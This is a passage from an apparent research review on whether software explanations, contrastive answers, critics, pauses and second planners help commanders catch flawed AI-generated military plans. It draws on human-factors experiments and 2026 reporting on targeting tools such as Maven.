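Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer, while 19 of the other 20 pilots went north. Three of the sketching pilots never looked at the wind display. In the third case, one sketching pilot flew around the storms to the east and burned 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed, and another chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the program. The program's suggestions were useful when its model was good enough for the problem, but probably harmful when the model left out something important.

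The researchers found no apparent relationship between the pilots' flying experience and how well they did. With ten pilots in each group, the study may have been too small to detect one, but the result gives little support to the idea that experienced officers notice flaws that novices miss.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, analyzed the pilots and dispatchers together. They concluded that a suggestion made early, while people are still working on the problem, can change how people assess the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor suggestion can then strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

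Smith et al. call software "brittle" when it fails in situations that its design doesn't cover. This can happen because the designers did not anticipate a situation, deliberately simplified the problem to save time or money, misjudged how the software would behave, or made an error in building it. Any of these could explain why an Air Force tool recommended an infrared weapon under cloudy skies.

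A commander who receives a finished course of action (COA) is in much the same position as the pilots who used the automatic version. An explanation attached to it has to overcome the influence of a recommendation the commander has already seen.

### Software that shows its reasons

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have studied explanation more directly, under the name "agent transparency". Their model divides the information software can show into three levels: the intended action, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the forecast. In the 40-minute example, the first level would be the plan to use the drone, the jammer and the aircraft. The second would be that the aircraft is more likely to hit than the missile, and the third would be the 0.72 probability of success and any uncertainty about it.

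Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested different levels of transparency on people playing operators who directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle on missions. The same laboratory later cited the results as evidence that seeing the software's reasoning can improve performance and reduce bias toward its advice without adding to the workload. But better performance doesn't by itself show that people caught more bad plans, because performance can also improve when they accept more good ones.

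In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues counted the two kinds of mistake separately. They ran two experiments, each with 60 people recruited through the University of Central Florida, whose average age was 21. They excluded five other recruits who fell asleep during their sessions.

Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town. During three half-hour missions, a program called RoboLeader recommended leaving the planned route 18 times, and 6 of those recommendations were wrong. Participants could recognize the wrong ones from messages in which their headquarters confirmed some reported hazards and said that others had cleared. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation.

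In each experiment, twenty people saw only the recommendation, and another twenty also saw the reason for it, such as a reported hazard on the road. The remaining twenty saw the reason and how many hours ago the report had come in. The map showed hazards only on the planned route in the first experiment. In the second, it showed hazards on both routes, and the longer reasons included how much weight the software gave each hazard.

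| What the software displayed | Experiment 1: wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Experiment 1: right advice rejected (of 12) | Experiment 2: wrong advice accepted (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

In the first experiment, people who saw only the recommendation accepted more than half of the wrong advice, while those who also saw the reason accepted about a fifth, a statistically significant difference. People who saw the reason also rejected slightly more of the right advice, but that difference could be due to chance. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that an explanation can help people catch a bad recommendation, rather than just making them agree or disagree more often overall.

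The reasons probably worked because participants had other information to check them against. If RoboLeader recommended a detour because of a hazard, and headquarters had reported that the hazard was gone, the reason contradicted the report. Similarly, an officer can dispute the drone's 0.9 chance of a track only if they already know about the cloud.

Showing participants the age of the report made them worse at catching wrong advice. Older reports are less reliable, but the participants had no way to judge whether four hours was too old. Wright and colleagues conclude that the extra detail was ambiguous and encouraged people to go along with the software. Planning software that shows a source or date next to every number may have the same problem. A commander can easily see why "from trials in clear weather" matters on a cloudy day, but may not know what to make of "updated four hours ago".

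It is less clear why the extra detail did harm. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), an analysis of eye movements by Wright and colleagues, suggests that people who saw the most information were probably overwhelmed, while those who saw no reasons were probably complacent. But in the first experiment, the people who saw the most information reported the least time pressure and frustration, which doesn't seem to fit with being overwhelmed.

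In the second experiment, the reasons made no significant difference. People who saw hazards on both routes but no reasons accepted 1.00 of the 6 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. That is about as few as the group that saw reasons in the first experiment. The two experiments used different people, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing groups within one experiment. Still, the result suggests that basic facts about the alternative can provide much of the benefit of an explanation. For a commander, that might mean a map of the ship, the satellite and the weather that shows the options before the software gives reasons for one of them.

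In the first experiment, the group that caught the most wrong advice gave the software the lowest scores for trust and ease of use. A developer who chose among the three displays by trust ratings would have picked the one that included the age of the report. People using that display accepted more than twice as much wrong advice as people who saw the reason alone.

### Explanations of AI advice in general

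Most experiments on AI advice are outside planning, usually on tasks where people choose between a few answers. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 such studies, which combines their results statistically and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

People who received AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who worked alone (a standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person). An average person with the advice and explanations would outscore about 70 percent of people working alone. But most of that gain came from the advice. People who received explanations scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who received the same kind of advice without them, so an average person with explanations would outscore about 54 percent of people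 with advice alone, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which depends on things like whether it clearly assigned people to groups at random. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with the lowest. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that highlighted the most important inputs, those that gave similar examples, and those that described what would have to change for the AI to give another answer. The last type resembles the break-even values a planner could show.

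These averages measure how many decisions people got right overall, which can improve even if they catch fewer errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

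If the AI were right 80 percent of the time, then at those rates people without explanations would decide correctly in 63.9 percent of cases (0.8 × 69.9 + 0.2 × 40.0), and people with explanations in 67.2 percent (0.8 × 74.6 + 0.2 × 37.7). Explanations would raise overall accuracy by 3.3 points even though people would catch slightly fewer of the AI's errors.

The better the planner, the less a reviewer's overall accuracy depends on catching its errors. The best tool in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment produced valid COAs 97 percent of the time. A reviewer who caught every flaw in that tool's COAs would be three percentage points more accurate than one who caught none, but the missed flaws could include the most serious mistakes.

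Rare flaws also increase the share of rejected plans that are good. In the convoy experiment, the group that did best when given reasons still rejected about 9 percent of the right recommendations. If a commander did equally well on 100 COAs, 3 of them flawed, they would reject two or three flawed COAs and about nine good ones. A commander who learns that most of these rejections were mistakes may stop rejecting plans.

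*Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely examining their accuracy or logic. This may be a risk with COA-GPT, the Army's language-model planner, which supplies an argument for every plan, good or bad.

The convoy experiment may have had a better result because its participants received separate messages. Someone who sees only the AI's answer and its explanation can judge whether the explanation is coherent, but may be unable to check whether it is true. No experiment here tested this reason directly.

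### Do contrastive answers help?

Contrastive explanations seem more promising. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested them on software that chooses actions according to its goals, beliefs and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches coffee from a staff kitchen, which requires a staff card. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six facts, while the answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" needs only two, that the agent's own card was available and that the agent preferred to use it.

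Winikoff analyzed answers from 104 people recruited online. Each read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and a third got none.

On a five-point scale, people who got contrastive explanations typically rated their trust in the pancake robot at 3.5 and in the drone at 3.67, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for people who got full explanations. The contrastive group was also more confident that the software had done the right thing, but the difference was significant in only two of the six situations. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who got full explanations were less confident in the software than people who got none.

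The evidence for the benefit is fairly weak. Winikoff removed 27 people whose short and long answers about trust disagreed too much, and trust was one of his outcomes. The difference in trust for the drone was only just significant. More importantly for commanders, the software in the study was trustworthy, so greater confidence in it was justified. The study therefore can't show whether a contrastive answer would help anyone notice a wrong action, and the extra confidence could be harmful if the software made a mistake.

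*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) included wrong advice. It compared ordinary explanations, which argue only for the AI's choice, with contrastive ones, which also say why another choice is worse. People over-relied on the AI to a similar degree with both. One reason was that the alternative in a contrastive explanation could also be poor, and people took the better of the two options without looking for a third.

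In another version of the experiment, people made their own choice before they saw the contrastive explanation. Earlier research had found that deciding first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. Here it did not reduce over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, possibly because the contrastive explanation gave reasons against the choice the person had just made. A commander who suggests the satellite and gets a precise explanation of why it is 0.16 worse is in the same position, and in low cloud that explanation would be wrong.

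Leaving out what two options have in common can also hide a flaw. Suppose the commander asks, "Why the aircraft and not the missile?" A good contrastive answer would be that the aircraft hits with probability 0.8 and the missile with 0.7, and that there is time to bring in the jammer. Both plans use the drone, so the answer would leave out its 0.9 chance of getting a track. If low cloud has cut that chance to 0.4, the two plans actually score 0.32 and 0.28, while the satellite and missile would score 0.56. The commander gets a correct answer but approves the aircraft plan without learning that the satellite and missile would be much better.

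The coffee example works the same way. The contrastive answer omits, among other things, the agent's belief that Ann, whose office has better coffee, is out. Someone who had just seen Ann at her desk could have corrected the agent only after getting the longer answer.

Contrastive answers are attractive because they are short, but they are short because they leave out information, including assumptions that all the options share. Winikoff found that once a full explanation exceeds about ten facts, the contrastive one stays roughly the same length however long the full one gets. A contrastive answer therefore leaves out more as the plan gets larger. A commander would need some other way to see the shared assumptions, such as the list of break-even values described earlier.

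### Evidence on commanders

None of these experiments tested whether explanations help serving commanders catch flaws in recommended plans. The defense studies among them are all American, and laboratories in other countries may have run such a test. Armed forces also do not publish everything they learn from their trials.

The closest study with serving military personnel is *Leading the Convoy*, which compared 29 special operations members (average age 38) with 126 undergraduates (average age 19). Each person chose a convoy route and could follow an automated tool's recommendation, a human adviser's, or neither. The study measured whose advice people relied on, how risky the situation seemed to them and how hard they found the task, but it did not test explanations.

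The Air Force's DASH experiments involved working battle managers, but the public accounts don't show whether the reasons the tools gave helped anyone spot a bad recommendation.

It is hard to predict how commanders would differ from the people in these studies. Commanders have a staff, and often reports the planner hasn't seen, so they may have more facts to check an explanation against than a student in a simulator, which would make explanations more useful to them. But the student saw every message from headquarters, while a commander sees only what the staff pass on and may not know about the cloud. The airline pilots are the closest match in experience, and four of the ten who received automatic suggestions still accepted a poor route.

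One obstacle to a proper test is that it would need many commanders. Suppose commanders without explanations accept a flawed plan 40 percent of the time, and explanations cut this to 20 percent. If each commander judged a single flawed plan, researchers would need about 80 commanders in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Having each commander judge several flawed plans would reduce the number, but not proportionally, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. The test would also need enough good plans that commanders couldn't score well by rejecting everything.

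## What makes a reviewer more likely to find the flaw?

In the convoy experiment, a stated reason helped people reject bad advice, probably because they could compare the reason with messages from headquarters. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain such results by the effort that checking takes. A person who receives a recommendation can accept it, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so if checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the recommendation. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier.

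One study asked online volunteers to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first experiment also saw the AI's suggested path drawn on the maze. The drawn path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits.

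Another group got the path in words ("left, up, right"). They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw it drawn, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the display turned the path blue wherever it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

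Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reached a similar view by comparing 29 published tests of explanations. In all five tests where the explanation let people check the answer, the person and the software together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the recommendation and a confidence score were enough to produce the gain without the explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern may look somewhat stronger than it is.

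Experiments with working professionals also fit this account. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, report that LIME, SHAP and a third standard method did not improve fraud analysts' decisions about real online purchases. These methods show which details affected the software's score, but not whether the purchase was fraudulent. In another study, standard highlights made people who were matching documents more confident and less accurate. Highlighting the passages the two documents shared improved their choices.

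### What is cheap to check in a plan

Some statements about a plan are easy to check if the display is right, and others are not.

| Statement | What would make it quick to check |
|---|---|
| The route avoids the storms | The route drawn on the weather map |
| The strike comes before the target leaves | A timeline with the strike at minute 35 and the departure at minute 40 |
| The drone will get a track | The cloud report next to the drone's 0.9 |
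| No better plan exists | For four possible plans, a list of all four; for ten targets, nothing a person could read |

Fok and Weld use a maze to illustrate the last row. The software is asked which of three exits is closest and draws a path to one of them. The path shows that the exit can be reached, but not that the others are farther away, so the person still has to solve most of the maze. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to all three exits would help, though they did not test this. The equivalent for a plan is to show the best plan for each weapon or sensor next to the recommended one.

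Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps people check the answer. A language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but a timeline drawn from its plan is still useful for checking the plan. Faithfulness matters more to an officer who is learning, over many plans, when to trust the planner.

In the maze experiments, whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall that everyone could see. Errors in real plans are not always so visible. A planner that has no data on cloud is like maze software whose map is missing a wall, and its path will look fine to anyone who checks it against the same map. The airline pilots could easily check each route because it was drawn on a weather map, but the map showed the same forecast that the program had relied on. Making a plan easy to check helps only if the reviewer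 checks it against something the planner did not use.

### Making a plan before seeing the software's

Reviewers who have already worked out their own answer can compare it with the software's, and are less likely to start from the software's framing of the problem. Layton and colleagues saw signs of this in the pilots who drew their own routes.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 online workers. Each looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They either chose an answer before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. The three designs did about equally well, so the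 results combine them.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Wrong advice from the AI cut the share of right answers by 41 percentage points, and designs that made people think first recovered 19 of those points. Overall accuracy hardly changed with these designs, which implies people also rejected more of the AI's right answers. By a rough calculation from the table, when the AI was right, people's accuracy was 67 percent with the designs and 72 percent without them. That trade-off may suit a commander, because missing a flawed plan can do far more harm than delaying a good one.

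People tended to trust and like a design less if they did better with it when the AI was wrong. When the researchers counted both the ingredient to remove and its replacement, the extra thinking significantly improved results on the meals the AI got wrong only for people who enjoy mental effort.

This remedy failed in the experiment on contrastive explanations described earlier, possibly because the software presented reasons against the person's own choice. It may therefore help to ask commanders to write down their reasons as well as their plan. A commander who has written "satellite, because of the cloud" can weigh that fact against the software's answer that the satellite is 0.16 worse.

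Staff in DASH-2 took several minutes over each course of action, so drawing up a whole plan first takes a long time. A commander could instead name a sensor, a weapon and their main worry before seeing the recommendation, much as reviewers do in After-Action Review for AI. None of these experiments tested whether such a short answer works as well as a full plan.

### Software that criticizes the commander's plan

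Software can look for faults in a person's plan instead of proposing its own. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a report for Canada's defense research agency, describes how such programs, called critics, work. A critic takes in the problem and the person's solution, then either checks the solution against rules or compares it with a solution of its own. The agency planned to study a critic for military courses of action.

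Irandoust argues that critics can work with limited knowledge, so they suit problems that nobody can describe completely. In the 40-minute example, a planner that has no information about cloud recommends the drone. If the commander proposes the satellite and missile, a critic that checks rules will raise no objection because the plan meets the deadline, so the missing information does no harm. If the commander proposes the satellite and aircraft, the same critic will report that the strike would come five minutes too late. But a critic that compares the commander's plan with its own would repeat the planner's mistake, objecting that the satellite and missile score 0.16 less than the drone plan.

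Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared the two roles in a pilot study that a journal put online in 2020, *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*. They had 32 certified medical technologists identify antibodies in patients' blood. One version of the software completed parts of the analysis when asked, and the other criticized the technologists' work as they did it. The technologists made 29 percent more errors with the first version. They were professionals doing their own job, but the study was small and the task was diagnosis rather than planning.

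Language models can criticize a person's reasoning as well as their answer. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared a model that gave people feedback on their own reasoning with one that made direct suggestions. The feedback generally led to better outcomes and more reflection, while the suggestions took less effort and gave people ideas for new directions. A critic may not offer new directions, so a commander whose plan is sound but who never considered the missile might get no comment at all.

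### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that software should often hold back its recommendation. In this approach, which Miller calls "evaluative AI", the software would filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, and the person would choose an option and ask for the evidence for and against it. For the drone, the display might list its ten-minute arrival and good trial results as evidence for it, and the lack of any trial in cloud as evidence against it.

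*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested the proposal in two experiments, neither of them on planning. The software showed how strongly each piece of evidence supported or counted against an option. People who used it decided more accurately and over-relied on the software less than people who got a recommendation with an explanation, but they rejected slightly more right answers. They also paid more attention to the evidence on the screen than to their own background knowledge. That could be harmful when the fact that matters most to a commander, such as the cloud outside, isn't on the screen. The display was hard to read, so a follow-up study, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), added written descriptions.

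The largest recent trial with professionals gives less support for withholding advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 228 US critical care physicians chose how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. The researchers picked difficult cases, on which the AI usually gave poor advice.

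| What physicians saw | Chose a best-rated treatment | Would have, by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but no group differed significantly from physicians working without advice. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to it on the grid of options, and these choices were much better than those farther away. Some physicians who got several options were frustrated that the options pointed in opposite directions.

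In this study, physicians who saw options to consider picked listed treatments far more often than unaided physicians did, and about as much when the list was poor as when it was good. This shows that a short list is not a safeguard by itself. Commanders could respond the same way to the short lists that planners give them. The study did not fully test Miller's idea, because the lists came without evidence for and against each option.

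### Pauses and prompts

A pause, like the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, gives a reviewer time to think. A prompt also directs the reviewer to a question about the plan.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how people review a plan. The researchers gave 214 people online five writing tasks, such as summarizing product reviews. For each task, an AI had written a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second group named the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

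The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet people thought the question about a failed step was more helpful, so here too users favored the less effective design.

Asking for an assumption could also reveal what a software-generated list omits. An officer who has to say what the drone's step takes for granted might answer "a clear sky". Ghosh and colleagues did not test this directly. Their participants could choose from ready-made answers and had everything they needed to find the errors on the screen, including the source documents.

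These steps also take time. With roughly 300 options per problem, as in DASH-2, a 30-second wait on each would add two and a half hours. It makes more sense to use the pause and the question only for the plan the commander is about to approve. People may also start answering a routine prompt without thinking, and a study with five tasks is too short to reveal this.

### A second planner as a challenger

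A commander could also run a second planner or a simulator and compare its results with the first planner's. The commander could then use the differences to choose which plans need a closer look, instead of applying the slower checks to every plan.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied experts making urgent decisions about life-saving treatment. It found that recommendations that conflicted with a participant's first decision often led them to reconsider, while displays that only summarized information may not have. In the sepsis trial, one physician felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision", and spent more time thinking about the patient as a result. In both studies, a single AI challenged the physician's judgment, and neither tested a second program that challenges the first.

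A challenger can also mislead. Sepsis physicians who saw one recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 8.0 percent for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Showing the commander why the two planners disagree would help more than showing two competing plans, and the software can do this by scoring each plan with both planning models. Suppose the challenger bases its sensor figures on current weather reports and gives the drone a 0.4 chance of getting a track.

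| Plan | First planner | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, jammer and aircraft | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Satellite and missile | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The two models agree on the satellite plan, so their disagreement must come from the other plan. Comparing their figures shows that they differ on the drone, and a drone pilot can then determine which figure is right.

If the drone's 0.9 is wrong and both planners get it from the same database, they will agree on the wrong plan, and the commander may be more confident in it than before. Suppose 10 plans in every 100 are flawed, and the challenger misses a fifth of the flaws it has the data to detect. If it has separate data for everything, it misses two flawed plans. If half of the flaws come from data the planners share, it misses those five and one of the other five, six in total. A different search algorithm would not help with the shared flaws. The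 challenger needs its own weather reports, its own estimates of how well weapons work, or a simulator whose enemy behaves differently, and a separate group of people would have to keep them up to date.

### Practice with planted flaws

A commander rarely finds out whether approving a plan was right. Fok and Weld warn against judging a decision by its outcome. In the 40-minute example, the recommended plan fails 28 times in 100 even when every figure in it is correct, so one missed target is weak evidence that the commander should have rejected it. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the organizers know in advance which plans are bad. Airport security uses the same method. Software sometimes inserts the image of a weapon into a bag's X-ray and records whether the screener reports it.

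Staff could mix deliberately flawed plans with sound ones during exercises and tell reviewers afterwards which flaws they missed. One plan might assign the same jammer to two tasks at once. Another might send an optical drone under low cloud, with the weather report available separately. The results would show how often each reviewer catches a flaw and how often they reject a good plan. They could also show whether a new display or prompt helps.

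Measuring one person's detection rate takes many plans. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted flaws has a measured rate of 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 percent. Narrowing that range to within ten points either way would take about 90 flawed plans, plus the sound ones. A staff-wide rate is easier to measure and is enough for comparing two displays.

None of the studies here tests whether such practice makes people better at finding flaws in plans. Vasconcelos and colleagues trained all their volunteers on mazes that included wrong suggestions, and told them after each maze whether they had been right, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common errors in reasoning. That teaching differs from practice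 with feedback, but the result is still a reason not to rely on training alone.

Reviewers may also be more alert in an exercise where they expect flaws than in a real operation where 97 plans in 100 are sound. Planting flaws during routine work would give a more realistic detection rate, but the software would have to reveal each planted flaw before anyone could act on the plan. Organizers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and an officer who always notices a double-booked jammer may still miss a problem caused by cloud.

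## Can a commander use explanations at the speed of current systems?

The volunteers who questioned a 13-step warehouse plan spent 24 minutes on it, and reviewers in the After-Action Review experiment spent 10 to 40 minutes on a single decision. US commanders now have software that produces options in seconds.

### What commanders have in 2026

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced Agent Network in June 2026. An agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, often in several steps. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". They do not select or strike targets on their own, and the commander makes every decision.

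The announcement does not specify whether an option comes with reasons, sources or rejected alternatives. If a language model writes the reasons, they may not be the real ones, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports that an intelligence security official from outside the program called it a major challenge to track how every agent is performing, and expected governing them all to be nearly impossible. The article also cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. Models that reason at length can do more computation, which may be why the newest ones plan so much better, but they have less time to do it when an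 option must appear within seconds.

Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, is already in wide use. The Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that it had more than 50,000 users and that, together with a data platform, it had helped US forces strike about 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

More is publicly known about Maven's display. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes official demonstrations in which a user selects a target that AI has detected and compares nearby aircraft and other strike assets on constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can also propose and rank the assets. The user then orders the strike from the same screen.

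Such a comparison is a simple contrastive explanation, but it can mislead if it omits what determined the ranking. In the 40-minute example, comparing only the times would favor the drone and missile, which take 22 minutes, over the recommended plan, which takes 35. The commander would also need the two hit probabilities to see why the planner preferred the aircraft, and would need to know where the drone's 0.9 came from to question either plan.

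Neither CSIS nor Stanley describes how Maven's algorithm weighs these factors or whether users can see the weights. The classified displays may show more than the demonstrations do. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists other AI tools in Maven that create and test courses of action and estimate civilian harm, and notes that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

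### How long a review would take

In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, one company's tool produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. One person spending two minutes on each would need more than 200 hours to review them.

Nobody would try to review all 6,000 plans. They covered about 20 problems, so reviewing only the top plan for each, at two minutes per plan, would take 40 minutes, which fits within the hour. Reviewing three plans per problem would take two hours. A reviewer can therefore keep up only if software first discards nearly all of the plans.

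CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. One person approving them all without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many officers presumably shared the work, and staff may have prepared many of the strikes before the war. But at 24 minutes a plan, 1,000 plans would still take 400 hours, or 50 officers each working an eight-hour shift.

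Stanley credits the software with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and with cutting the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. If some steps take seconds while coordination still takes hours, an explanation could fit into those hours without delaying the strike.

Explanations are hard to use partly because time is short and partly because most plans are sound. Suppose 3 plans in 100 are flawed, as with the best tool in DASH-3, and a reviewer flags 70 percent of the flawed plans and 10 percent of the sound ones. The two flagging rates are assumptions.

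| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Sound plans | 9.7 | 87.3 | 97 |
| All plans | 11.8 | 88.2 | 100 |

The reviewer flags about 12 plans, only 2 of them truly flawed, and passes about 1 flawed plan. The review is still worth doing because it cuts the share of flawed plans among those approved from 3 percent to 1 percent. But over 1,000 plans, nine flawed ones would get through, or 21 if haste lowered the reviewer's detection rate from 70 to 30 percent.

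At a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI's growing role in identifying targets leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the same reporting, adds that operators may not have time to check the data from targeting systems, and that it becomes hard to establish whether an operator made a meaningful judgment about the target before the strike.

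This was apparently the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Its five witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A log of when an officer opened a plan, which questions they asked and what they changed would address the witnesses' concern about proof, because it would be better evidence of a review than a recorded approval.

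### Letting staff ask the questions

A commander does not have to question every plan personally. *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, published by Global Security Review, describes a process in which analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike, and the commander makes the final decision. The US Army's targeting manual makes the commander the final authority on how much risk to accept.

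Staff can work in parallel, and each may have information the planner lacks. In the 40-minute example, a drone pilot could check the 0.9 chance of a track while a lawyer considers the civilians near the target. The commander would then need only a short report, such as "the drone's chance of a track is 0.4 in this cloud, so we recommend the satellite and missile".

The weakness is that the same software lets armies manage with far fewer staff. CSIS quotes an assessment that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the old work was clerical. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that people used to spend about 3 percent of their time on analysis and the rest on getting the data. If that held for the Iraq cell, its 2,000 staff did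 about 60 people's worth of analysis, which is still three times what 20 people could do.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many planners with different expertise. By contrast, he says, it is almost impossible to understand how an AI made a decision. This second claim is too strong for planning software that uses an explicit planning model, but questioning any plan still takes enough people to suggest alternatives.

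The remaining staff may also share one another's blind spots. Stanley praises Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" that gives everyone from the front-line operator to the president the same view. That saves much time, but an error in the data then reaches everyone who might have caught it. RUSI attributes the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians, to what appears to have been faulty historical data. RUSI calls this a human error, caused by a lack of diligence in checking intelligence. In the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, doubts that people who double-check AI can catch every mistake.

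Adding a second reviewer has limited benefit because it also lets more flawed plans through. Suppose a senior officer reviews the 12 flagged plans again, with the same detection rates as the first reviewer and independent judgment. The officer would restore about 9 of the 10 sound plans but also 0.6 of the 2.1 flawed ones, raising the number of flawed plans approved from 0.9 to 1.5 in every 100. To help more, the second review has to be better than the first, which requires more time or new information.

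### Settling the limits beforehand

A commander could instead spend the available time on the planner's instructions. Before the fighting starts, the commander would set the objective, the lowest acceptable probability of success, the areas that are off limits and the units to hold back. Half an hour spent on these limits affects all 6,000 plans, because software can apply them almost instantly.

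Explanations are easier to use at this stage because nobody is waiting for a strike. The software could show that requiring a 0.70 probability of success would commit the only jammer, or that two of the limits conflict, and the commander could think about it overnight.

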